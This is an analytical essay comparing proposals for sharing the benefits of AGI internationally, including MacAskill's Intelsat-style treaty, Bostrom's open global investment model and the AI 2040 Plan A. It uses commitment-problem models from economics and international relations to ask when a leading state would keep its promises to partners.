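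The scheme would prevent the United States from decrypting the weights alone, as intended. But six of the eight US partners could decrypt them without the United States and run the drug-design model in their own data centres, even after losing the vote on it. This would give allies more power than their votes do, so Washington would probably reject the scheme unless decryption always required its share.

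Split custody protects the weights only while they are in storage. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. If six founders agreed to run the model in an American data centre, American officials might obtain a usable copy. Some chips keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which makes copying harder, but a government could spend months trying to get around this protection. The company that trained the model would also have handled the weights before the project divided them.

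The kill switches also protect against a government that seizes the data centres, if the other founders use them before that government moves the weights elsewhere. MacAskill thinks it plausible that the United States would reject them. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Germany could then weaken the project in protest but could not stop it. The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the split weights, so a government that signed it as written would have only its votes and the computers on its territory.

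### What non-members would receive

To be in good standing, a country must not train a model above the limit without permission, or commit cyber attacks "or other aggressive action" against members. In return, it would get a share of the profits, and could trade in products made with AI and buy access to the models the project chose to offer. The members would promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty and to give it "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", a phrase MacAskill does not define. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

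The money is the most definite of these benefits. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If the project made a trillion dollars in a year and 190 countries were in good standing, Ghana would receive about 480 million dollars, or 14 dollars a person. The United States would receive 520 billion dollars, about 1,500 dollars a person, as the return on its investment. Ghana would pay nothing for its share, and its government could spend the money as it liked. O'Keefe also lists cash as a benefit of his plan but gives no amount or formula.

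Access to models is less secure. The clause gives Ghana a right to buy whatever the project puts on sale, so the members could keep their promise while withholding every model Ghana wanted. Only members would have the right to buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which buyers in most countries can already get. A non-member would therefore lose the right to train a frontier model and might also be unable to run someone else's on its own machines.

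Members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member was in good standing. Whether this rule helped or hurt a non-member would depend on its default status. If countries started in good standing and could lose it only by a vote, the United States could not remove Ghana on its own. If countries had to apply for good standing, the United States could keep any of them out. MacAskill's draft is clearer on membership. Members would vote on whether to exclude a willing applicant, so a country could join unless two thirds of the votes were against it.

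### Whether the United States would join

MacAskill chose the 52 per cent share because he thinks the United States would not accept less. He acknowledges that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any meaningful say over AGI.

The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If the investors paid for the reserved 10 per cent in proportion to their own shares, the United States would provide about 58 per cent of the money and receive 52 per cent of the profits. On a run of that size, it would still save more than 400 billion dollars compared with building alone.

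The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build a rival, as European governments did with Airbus. MacAskill admits that much of this is far outside what governments would do today. He thinks they would act differently if they believed that superintelligence was near and that they might lose all power over their future. The allies did not act together when the United States cut off Fable 5 for 19 days, but briefly losing a commercial product is a weak test of how they would respond to a much greater danger.

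MacAskill adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so would give up little. For the same reason, allies would probably gain little by persuading it. If they demanded a smaller American share, their threats would have to be credible.

The original Intelsat gives mixed evidence on whether the United States would join an AGI version. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States offered a joint satellite system without serious pressure from abroad, and that it depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. But they expect the military uses of AGI to matter more than those of satellites did. Intelsat struggled to get technical information from American military satellite programmes because of arms-export rules. They suggest that limiting membership to the Five Eyes intelligence partners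 would reduce this problem. That would leave out the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose chip industries give the allies much of their bargaining power.

Allies may find it harder to improve the terms later than Intelsat's members did. MacAskill's treaty is temporary and requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the 1960s, the Americans agreed to renegotiate Intelsat partly because everyone expected their lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance in AI grows. By the deadline, it could have had AGI for five years while holding a majority of the votes. The allies would do better to write a declining American share into the original treaty.

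MacAskill tentatively regards an international project as the best feasible option, but he worries that such an unusual institution would make slow or bad decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will make their systems follow human intentions for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, there would be less reason to ban rival developers, and other countries could keep choosing between suppliers.

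## Sharing through ownership or publication: Bostrom's investment model and AI 2040

Under MacAskill's treaty, hospitals abroad would get a model only if enough members voted to deploy it. Two other designs try to spread benefits without relying on a later decision to release anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies developing AGI, so that they owned part of the gains before anyone knew how large those gains would be. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would have companies publish nearly all their research as they did it.

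### Buying shares in the developers

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes his proposal as basically the status quo. Private companies would continue to develop AGI under government regulation, but they would sell shares widely, including abroad, and the host government, probably the American one, would promise not to take them over. When he wrote, anyone could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic chose their investors. Bostrom says he holds this view without great conviction. He leaves open whether there should be one leading developer or several, and he intends the model mainly for the years before full superintelligence.

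Shareholders gain when the company pays dividends or its share price rises. The board decides on dividends, but a shareholder who needs money can sell shares without its approval. Bostrom would encourage even rival governments to invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent of the company for any one country.

In Bostrom's model, voting power need not match ownership. In his illustration, anyone in the world could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes or a thousand. If 2 per cent of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, a country that held 1 per cent of the company in one-vote shares would get 1 per cent of the dividends but only about 0.05 per cent of the votes. MacAskill's treaty would instead match votes to ownership.

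People who buy shares benefit only from gains that the price does not already reflect. A reader who commented on Bostrom's paper had declined to invest in Anthropic when its first funding round valued it at 1 billion dollars. By August 2025 the company was planning a round at 170 billion. Ten million dollars would have bought 1 per cent of the company at the first valuation and about 0.006 per cent at the later one. The reader objected that Bostrom's model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10 per cent on incomes above a trillion dollars, as long as rates stayed well short of confiscation.

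### What governments would keep

A share would not give its owner the right to use the model. The host government could still block a product, halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, vet staff and restrict exports. Bostrom accepts that the government might keep the best systems from foreigners on security grounds, and perhaps from its own citizens. If a foreign fund had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, it would have kept its stake during the 19 days when the fund's staff could not use Fable 5. Other governments could regulate or ban AI products on their own territory.

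The American government would give up the option to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their stakes. It would also have to relax some of its present rules, which let a federal committee block foreign investments and let officials cap foreign ownership of defence contractors or limit foreign investors' voting rights and access to information.

### One per cent of a developer

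Suppose Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income abroad, holds 1 per cent of a developer worth 2 trillion dollars. In a normal year the company makes a pre-tax profit of 100 billion dollars and pays 21 billion of it in US corporate tax. It pays out half of the remaining 79 billion as dividends, so Norway receives 395 million. If the company invests the other half well, Norway's stake should also rise in value.

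The United States collects more than 50 times as much as Norway that year without owning any shares. Bostrom acknowledges that the home country would get most of the tax and that other governments might therefore prefer an Intelsat-style project.

If the US government decided that the technology was too dangerous for private hands, it could nationalise the company. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue for it in American courts. If Norway received the market price of 20 billion dollars for its stake, it would have lost nothing at that point, but it would miss 180 billion dollars of gains if the business then grew tenfold under government ownership.

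Officials also have cheaper ways to hurt shareholders. If they banned the company's best product, its share price might fall by three quarters. American courts rarely treat a regulation as a taking just because it makes a company less valuable, so Norway would probably get no compensation. The president could also freeze a foreign holder's assets under emergency powers. Bostrom notes that judges have often reviewed such freezes and that owners have sometimes been able to claim compensation afterwards, but the process can take years.

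| | Dividend that year | Norway's stake | Claim on later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trading | $395 million | $20 billion | Yes |
| Ban on the best product | Less, perhaps none | $5 billion | Yes, mostly if the ban ends |
| Freeze on Norwegian assets | Withheld | $20 billion, but Norway cannot sell | Yes, if the freeze ends |
| Nationalisation at market price | None | $20 billion in cash | No |

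Norway is an ally and an unlikely target for a freeze. China is a much more likely target, and Bostrom particularly hopes that owning shares will make rivals like China less inclined to race or to sabotage American companies. His protection is therefore weakest for the investors he most needs to reassure.

### The safeguards against expropriation

Bostrom still thinks that property rights protect foreigners better than a treaty does. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, as it overrode Roosevelt's less formal promises to Britain, but it cannot repeal the Fifth Amendment's protection of property that way. He finds few cases where the United States has set property rights aside, mostly in emergencies. During the Depression, Congress cancelled clauses that let creditors demand payment in gold. In the Second World War, many Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses when the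 government interned them, and in 1988 Congress awarded each survivor $20,000.

Even when a court rules in their favour, owners may not get back what they valued. Bostrom cites the case of the Black hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux and the army seized in the following decade. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded the tribe 100 million dollars. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth about 2 billion with interest, because they want the land. A state that bought shares to secure access to AGI would be similarly dissatisfied with monetary compensation.

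Bostrom suggests several protections beyond those in the Constitution. Officials could publicly pledge to respect the company's independence, and preferably write those pledges into laws and treaties. The company could lobby against nationalisation and put patents and other intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining firms do in unstable countries. It could also place data centres and copies of the weights abroad, so that the United States could not seize everything at once and other governments would have something to seize in return.

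The most elaborate safeguard is a shared switch-off for the American data centres. Each of a group of countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the computers would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could stop the computers by withholding their messages, but five could not. No single country would have a veto. However, a shutdown would end the service for every country, including those that wanted to keep it, and American officials with physical control of the data centres might find a way around the safeguard.

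Copies of the weights abroad would give thieves more targets, and the US government could block their export. The price of a buyout and the interests of other shareholders probably offer better protection. Buying out a company worth 2 trillion dollars would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year, and taking it for less would hurt American pension funds and politicians' own savings. Bostrom relies heavily on this deterrent, because rich and influential investors would have personal reasons to resist. But American investors would lose almost nothing if the government froze only one country's dividends.

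### Why Bostrom prefers companies to a state project

The case is partly practical, since investors would supply the money, companies already exist, and their owners would resist share sales far less than nationalisation. A dangerous product would also need approval from both the company and the government, whereas in a state project the government alone decides.

Bostrom also argues that shares would spread the gains more evenly than a national project would. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for global wealth, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so if a US project gave each of them an equal stake and foreigners nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

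That result depends on the national project sharing nothing abroad. If it kept 90 per cent of its profits for Americans and split the other 10 per cent equally among everyone on Earth, the coefficient would fall to about 0.86, a more equal result than under open investment. MacAskill's treaty reserves a share of that size. On Bostrom's measure, then, companies do better than a state project only if the state would not make or keep such a promise.

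### People with nothing to invest

People without savings cannot buy shares, and Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. But he argues they would probably have less under realistic alternatives such as an American Manhattan Project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and governments would tax some of the profits and spend the money on their citizens.

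The reply succeeds against a project that promises foreigners nothing, but it is weaker against a treaty that gives them money for free. In the earlier example of MacAskill's plan, Ghana received $480 million a year. At the dividend rate in the Norwegian example, a fund would have to buy about $24 billion of shares to pay Ghana the same amount. A charity with $24 billion might do more good by spending it on vaccines.

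OpenAI has proposed a way around the problem that would help Americans but not people in Ghana. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the company suggested a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to every citizen, whatever their starting wealth. It left the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that owning shares, directly or through a public fund, gives people more control than cash payments from the state. That control would matter if a later government wanted to stop the payments.

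### AI 2040 and research that everyone can read

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario running to 2040, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. The two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Without their action, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to *AI 2040*, the group's July 2026 announcement.

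A supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, explains how publication would work. Companies would still own the data centres where they develop models, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies logged everything. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into a database, and anyone could request material from it. Anyone could also rent computing power in the same data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

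Suppose a company discovered a better way to train a drug-design model. If it kept the method secret, it could deny Brazil any model trained that way. Under Plan A, a university in São Paulo could read about the method almost at once, and a company in Seoul could use it to train a competing model. The first company could still refuse to serve Brazil, but Brazil could turn to the one in Seoul. Nobody could withdraw the method once thousands of people had copied it.

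The project would keep secret the weights, the values a model computes as it runs, some of the training data and some training settings. Even the researchers could not look at the weights. According to the supplement, stolen weights would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. Only about one megabyte of data per second could leave the data centres, or 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and papers. Copying a one-terabyte model at that speed would take about twelve days, so the limit would slow a thief but not stop one. The project would also publish a copy of everything that left, which would make theft easier to spot.

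The public would depend on separate data centres for hosted access to the models themselves. The supplement treats continuing public access to frontier models as essential. Users doing research relevant to engineered pandemics would have to accept a record of what their AI did, so a chemist designing drugs might keep access but lose some privacy.

Publication would not give anyone chips. In the scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would require chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would move nearly all existing chips to data centres that both could inspect. The two governments expect to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Because they would control the chips, the power to withhold access to the model would pass from the company that made it to the two governments.

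### Who would get the money

Kokotajlo hopes the slower pace will leave time to distribute AI's benefits, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Publication should help, because companies that all know the same methods cannot charge much for them, so more of the gain would reach customers through lower prices. With dozens of companies in many countries, more governments would also have profits to tax.

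The plan would also limit some activities. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's complaint that it would cap computing power and robotics and create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the state restricts supply. In the discussion of that response, one of the planners replied that they propose several cap-and-trade schemes, in which a government limits the total and companies buy and sell permits for shares of it. The planner called this the most libertarian way to regulate.

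Trading makes a cap cheaper to meet, but who gains depends on who gets the permits first. If a cap allowed a million new robots a year and a permit sold for 10,000 dollars, the permits would be worth 10 billion dollars. A government that auctioned them could pay every citizen a dividend. If it gave them to existing manufacturers, their shareholders would get the money. A country with no allocation would have to buy permits from other countries. This part of the plan requires someone to decide who benefits, and the United States and China would have the most influence over that decision.

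### Ending publication

The first obstacle is getting publication started. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supports the idea but points out that it would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system of outside audits. The transparency supplement predicts opposition from the leading companies and much of the American executive branch.

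If officials later decided that publication was helping a terrorist group or a secret military project and stopped it, foreign readers would have no constitutional protection, and nobody would owe them compensation. Stopping would carry some disadvantage for the United States, because China could respond by closing its own data centres to American monitors. This makes the plan stronger in one respect than most promises to share, since each government needs openness to check that the other is not cheating.

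But the two governments could keep inspecting each other without letting anyone else read the research. The transparency supplement describes this as a workable alternative, with American and Chinese auditors inside the data centres and only approved, partly redacted reports for the public. It also describes a stricter version in which researchers live on site and only the models' weights leave, to be sent to the data centres that serve customers. Either arrangement would let the two governments verify the agreement. Brazil could no longer see new research, and could complain but not retaliate.

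The supplement recommends full publication because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. An official who had just discovered a secret project might reasonably disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, objects that the agreement has no decision procedures. Without them, a switch to redacted reports might require only a conversation between the US and Chinese governments.

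Readers abroad would at least keep what the companies had already published. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67 per cent of progress in methods would reach outsiders under full publication, 47 per cent under redacted reports and 14 per cent under the strictest version. On those figures, moderate secrecy would slow other countries without shutting them out.

How long the old methods stayed useful would depend on why publication had ended. If the two governments kept to the slow pace, a Brazilian laboratory could use the old methods for years. If the agreement collapsed and the race resumed, the methods could be out of date within months. Astral Codex Ten regards a collapse of the agreement, which would have to last eleven years, as the main risk of going too slowly. It cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026.

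## Which promises would survive a security objection

Under Plan A, the United States and China could agree to stop publishing AI research because someone dangerous was reading it. The other proposals let a government, a board or a group of members make similar decisions. The table compares what each proposal promises, who could refuse to deliver it, and what would make the project keep its promise.

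| Proposal | What it promises | To whom | Who decides on release | What enforces the promise | Security exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC's recommendation | Nothing specific | Nobody | Unspecified | Nothing | None needed |
| Harris and Harris | Unspecified benefits; a route to the market; profits | Allies; citizens; investors | US government | Nothing for allies or citizens | Implied: allies must stay aligned, and releases must not harm security |
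| Genesis Mission | Use of a research platform | Vetted researchers, companies and foreign partners | US energy secretary | Separate agreements | Yes, through secrecy and export law |
| Belfield | Model weights; consultation | Partner states | United States | Partners' next round of money and chips | Unwritten, but the computers are in the United States |
| Aschenbrenner | Joint development; peaceful benefits; no offensive use | Close allies; other compliant states | United States | Constitutional checks and allied influence | In effect: most civilian uses wait until the danger has passed |
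| Amodei | Chips, mutual defence, economic gains | Democracies, then states that meet the standards | Coalition members | Members keep the chips they hold | None written for the coalition; four narrow grounds in his domestic rules |
| O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, training, cash | States that follow the rules, especially poorer ones | Member states under common rules | Peer review, with no remedy | Yes, for models that endanger global security |
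| Petropoulos and colleagues | A share of the gains; some open research | Contributors; scientists | Board of member states | EU courts | Yes, case by case |
| EFAI | Open science | Researchers and start-ups | A company owned by the founding states | Statutes and licences, not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Leicht | An independent frontier model | Coalition members | Coalition governments | Resources committed at the outset | Unspecified |
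| MAGIC | Vetted discoveries; an equitable share of gains | Members | The consortium | No remedy | Yes: staff vet every finding |
| Intelsat for AGI | Profits and hosted access; chips and votes for members | Members; non-members in good standing | Two thirds of votes | Votes, and possibly kill switches and split weights | In effect: the project chooses what to offer |
| Bostrom | Dividends and share gains | Anyone who buys shares | The company, unless the host government objects | Property law; a shared switch-off | Yes for products, but investors keep their shares |
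| Plan A | Published research; hosted access | Everyone | American and Chinese governments | Mutual inspection | Weights and some data stay secret |

Most of the proposals let whoever controls the model decide whether to release it. The European laboratory and Bostrom's companies would be answerable to courts, but judges would be unlikely to order the release of a model that officials called dangerous. Several proposals have no written security exception, which is worse for recipients than having one, because a written exception can limit the grounds for refusal and require notice.

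### Why a sincere promise can fail

A government can break a promise it fully meant to keep. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the classic economic account of how this happens. They showed that even a government with fixed goals, which understands the effects of its actions and always picks the best policy for its current situation, typically gets worse results than if it followed a rule, because people predict what it will do and act on the prediction.

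"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. If people believed the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them, so they build the houses and army engineers then build the dams. The paper's patent example is closer to an AGI project. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage inventions. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, so the best policy at that point is to withhold the patent. An AGI project's partners are in the inventor's position once they have handed over their money and chips.

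Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at each date, given past decisions and that officials will choose the same way later. By this definition, withholding a sufficiently dangerous model is the consistent policy, even if everyone would have been better off with a binding promise to share it. They stress that this can happen even when officials consider the whole future, because officials may still ignore how expectations of their choice affected people who had to decide earlier. The 2004 Nobel Prize committee described this as a fundamental problem that affects many policy decisions.

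Governments honour most patents, partly because they want people to keep inventing. A project that expects to build AGI once, and to need its partners less afterwards, has a weaker incentive of this kind to keep its benefit-sharing promises.

States also face the problem that no court can make a powerful state pay. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when war harms both sides and they could divide the stakes in advance. One of his answers is the commitment problem. In his model, the distrust comes entirely from the situation, since neither side misreads the other's motives.

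Simple numbers can illustrate his argument. Two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stake is worth 10. State B has an even chance of winning a war now, but only a one in five chance from next year. It would lose 1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting now is therefore worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, it can get at most the full 1 this year. From next year, war would be worth only 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1 to B, so its stronger rival would offer just enough to match that, which is 0.1 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A promise of 0.45 every year would be worth 4.5 to B and would also be better for the rival than war, but next year the rival would have no reason to keep it.

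For an ally, the equivalent of fighting early would be to refuse to join the project, or to keep its own laboratory that duplicates much of the project's work. No ally would attack the United States over a drug-design model.

Fearon also explains why the prospect of future dealings may not help. He describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who trusts the wrong person dies and cannot retaliate. A partner that expected to lose all its influence once another state had AGI would be in a similar position. Most losses of access would be less final, as the 19 days without Fable 5 were.

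Powell (2006) traces all of Fearon's commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. AGI could cause such a shift, and the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to warn of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Plan A would make the shift slower and easier to reverse. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computers the other had added since signing, as described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

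### A numerical illustration

A short calculation can show when a project's holder would keep its promise and when a partner would join. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

The holder keeps its promise to share the model if B + L ≥ R. B is the income and goodwill it gains by sharing, L is the harm that partners can do to it if it refuses, and R is the security damage a release could cause multiplied by the probability of that damage.

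Suppose B is 30 and R is 60. While the project is under way, partners can withhold chips and money or speed up their own programmes, so L is 50. B + L is 80, which exceeds R, and an official could truthfully say that the project would keep its promise. By the time the model works, the partners have delivered their chips and closed their own programmes, so L has fallen to 10. B + L is now 40, which is less than R, so the holder breaks the promise, although the model is no more dangerous than everyone expected.

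The partner has to decide whether to join before any of this happens. Its share is worth 100 if delivered, joining costs 10, and the partner could achieve 30 alone. If p is the chance of delivery, joining makes sense when 100p − 10 ≥ 30, so p must be at least 40 per cent. A partner that foresaw the holder's choice would put p at zero and stay out. It would get 30 instead of the 90 that a reliable promise would have given it, and the project would not get its chips.

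In practice nobody knows R in advance. After L has fallen to 10, the holder will still deliver if R turns out to be 40 or less, so the partner should join if it thinks the chance of that is at least 40 per cent, a figure unrelated to the cutoff of 40 for R.

States with poor alternatives will accept worse odds. A state that could achieve only 5 alone would join even with a 15 per cent chance that the promise is kept. European governments were in roughly this position over satellites in the 1960s. According to Forethought, they considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated the best deal they could.

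| Situation | B | L | R | Does the holder deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before success | 30 | 50 | 60 | Yes, 80 against 60 |
| After success | 30 | 10 | 60 | No, 40 against 60 |
| After success, partners can still cost the holder an extra 25 | 30 | 35 | 60 | Yes, 65 against 60 |
| The same, but the model is more dangerous than expected | 30 | 35 | 90 | No, 65 against 90 |
| The holder shares medicines and keeps the model | 15 | 10 | 5 | Yes, 25 against 5 |

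With these numbers, partners need to keep L at 30 or more after the model works. A well-designed project could make that harder. In a discussion of the Intelsat model for Forethought, one comment suggested that membership would remove countries' incentive to develop frontier AI themselves. This would help stop the technology spreading but leave members with less to threaten.

Partners might do better to give up their programmes gradually. Fearon discusses concessions that strengthen whoever receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and war followed. Fearon adds in a note that bargaining can fail this way only if even the smallest possible concession sharply changes the balance of power. Otherwise the two sides can trade in small pieces. A partner could close its laboratories one at a time, each in return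 for a delivery. But a laboratory that has lost its best engineers is hard to restart, and the project's model might become decisive between two deliveries.

Partners could also make harsher threats. MacAskill's plan for Forethought mentions buying as many chips as possible and promising to use them only in an international project, and even cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. A belief that superintelligence was near would make such threats more credible and raise L. It would also raise R, because a government expecting a sudden leap has more to fear from sharing the model, so the partners might gain nothing overall.

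### Devices that raise the cost of refusal or remove the choice

Allied control of the chip supply raises L without American consent, because an embargo would hurt a project that wanted to train a larger model every year. If an embargo still imposed a loss of 25 on the holder after success, the promise would narrowly hold. But the holder's existing chips would go on working, and if it had a stockpile large enough to halve that loss, the promise would fail. The American-made substitutes that Harris and Harris want for some components would also reduce the loss, though over a longer period. The suppliers would lose a very large customer and might worry about American military protection. The threat of an embargo is therefore strong while the project is growing but doubtful once it has a decisive model. It does nothing for countries like Kenya unless the chip-making states are willing to act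 on their behalf.

Countries without chip industries could act together through trade. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal in which states certified as following safety standards would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Partners could apply the same restrictions to a project that broke its promises. Both sides would lose, and a small country that refused American AI products in protest at being cut off would reduce its own access to AI.

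Placing computers on allied soil comes closest to removing the holder's choice to cut off access. If a working copy of the model runs in Canada, Canadian hospitals keep their access unless the holder acts to stop it, such as by triggering a remote switch. Fearon's model supports this arrangement, because in it a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength if that keeps others in the deal. Similarly, European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

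A partner's computers are much less useful without the model's weights. If a Canadian data centre needed American approval to load the model each morning, the United States could stop it from running the model during a dispute. A full copy of the weights abroad would give the host partner the strongest protection. But each copy would also give thieves another target, and the host could seize the model and withhold it from the other partners. Whoever controls the weights is therefore unlikely to agree to a full copy abroad.

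Split custody of the key to the weights would also stop the holder from decrypting the model alone. A government that cut off its partners would lose its own access if they withheld their parts of the key, much as degrading GPS would have hurt American users. L would stay high for as long as the holder needed their cooperation. But running the model means decrypting it, so split custody works well for a model in storage and poorly for one in daily use. Forethought's draft treaty also limits the model's values, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. Partners would struggle to check this, and even a perfectly impartial model would be useless to them if someone switched it off.

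Outside adjudication also addresses the problem that the holder estimates R itself. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A project could likewise exaggerate a danger to protect its income. Suppose the true R is 35, but the holder would also gain 20 by keeping competitors out of the market. It compares 40 with 55, refuses, and attributes the whole 55 to security. An adjudicator who saw the test results could identify the 20 that is unrelated to security. Such a review would have helped France and Germany when the United States restricted their Symphonie satellites to protect Intelsat's income.

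*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes two checks inside the project. Auditors would examine how it managed risk, in addition to ordinary government oversight. A team separate from the risk managers would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Partners could reasonably ask for seats on that team.

An adjudicator does not protect a partner when the danger is real, because an honest one would agree with the holder. It might also take months to decide, and it could not force an unwilling government to hand over a model. It is moderately useful against bad excuses, because the holder would lose some goodwill if exposed, and most useful when the partner already has another way to retaliate.

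Money paid in advance can serve as a deposit or an inducement. A holder could leave 25 with a neutral bank, which would pay it to the partners if the holder failed to deliver. This has the same effect in the calculation as an embargo that costs 25. The holder could also pay partners when they joined. If a partner received 20 and kept it whatever happened, it would need 100p + 20 − 10 ≥ 30, so a 20 per cent chance of delivery would be enough. A payment of 40 would make joining worthwhile even with no chance of delivery, so the project would be buying the partner's cooperation. Dennis and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may be more likely to share windfall profits if the commitment is legally binding from the start.

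A government that believed it was about to control a decisive technology would worry little about losing a deposit. The bank's home country could freeze the account, and lawyers would argue over whether a refusal on security grounds counted as a failure to deliver. Partners could also take an early payment and secretly continue their own programmes. Even so, a deposit is the easiest of the devices to set up, and the best one for poor countries that have no chips or data centres to bargain with.

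None of these devices would work if officials thought release might kill millions of people. R would then be 1,000 rather than 60, and no embargo or deposit would be large enough. Most partners would not want the release either, because an engineered pandemic would reach them too. The devices matter most when the danger is moderate or uncertain.

### Are money and finished applications safer promises than weights?

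The simplest way to make a promise reliable is to offer something with a low R. Suppose a partner is promised medicines worth 45 to it instead of a model worth 100. The holder would deliver the medicines even after L had fallen to 10, as in the last row of the table above. The partner would gain 45 − 10 = 35, slightly more than the 30 it could achieve alone. A 20 per cent chance of receiving the model would be worth only 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10.

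Recipients may also value money more than in-kind benefits that cost the same, because it is more flexible, as Dennis and colleagues point out. A finance ministry can count the money it receives, but it would be hard to tell whether a hosted model was the project's best one or a weaker substitute. Payments from a public fund that held AI shares would probably rise as AI disrupted more of the economy, acting as a kind of insurance.

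The case for sharing model weights is that a country that has them no longer needs the donor's goodwill. The model will become outdated, but it will keep working even if aid is cut. A country that relies on money and imported medicines may also have a weaker bargaining position, because it learns little about building AI.

A promise to share money can fail without any security objection. R is close to zero, but taxpayers or shareholders have to fund the payment. If an annual payment cost the holder 50, and B and L still totaled 40, the holder would stop paying. Dennis and colleagues warn that directors may see sharing profits as a conflict with their duty to shareholders.

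*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that published models can spread income as well as capability, because users can build profitable services without paying the developer. According to the paper, this effect would probably be limited, since independent developers lack the computing power and money to put much pressure on the largest laboratories. Dennis and colleagues argue that any one AI resource may be of little use without the others. For example, the same model weights might be worth 100 units to Germany and 15 to Ghana, in which case Ghana would be better off receiving medicines instead.

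Recipients who accept applications rather than access to the model could still have more influence over what the project makes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that could acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them where markets fail to. It would work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need. A ministry in Nairobi could ask for a tool to detect a local crop disease without access to the model that designed it. The body would probably still depend on the leading laboratories for its best technology.

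On balance, money and finished applications are safer to promise than a frontier model's weights, if the project hands them over complete. A published drug formula, or a diagnostic program that runs on a hospital's own computer, poses little security risk and stays with the recipient. An application that sends every request to a remote model is a form of hosted access. The weights of outdated models may also be safe to promise.

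### What voters can do

Citizens of the state that runs the project can put pressure on its government in ways that foreigners can't. They can vote it out, and their representatives approve the budget and can question officials. A president who would ignore complaints from Canadian hospitals might listen to hospitals in Ohio. The government could lose support if voters found out it had broken a promise to them, and unlike the partners' leverage, this threat need not weaken once the model works.

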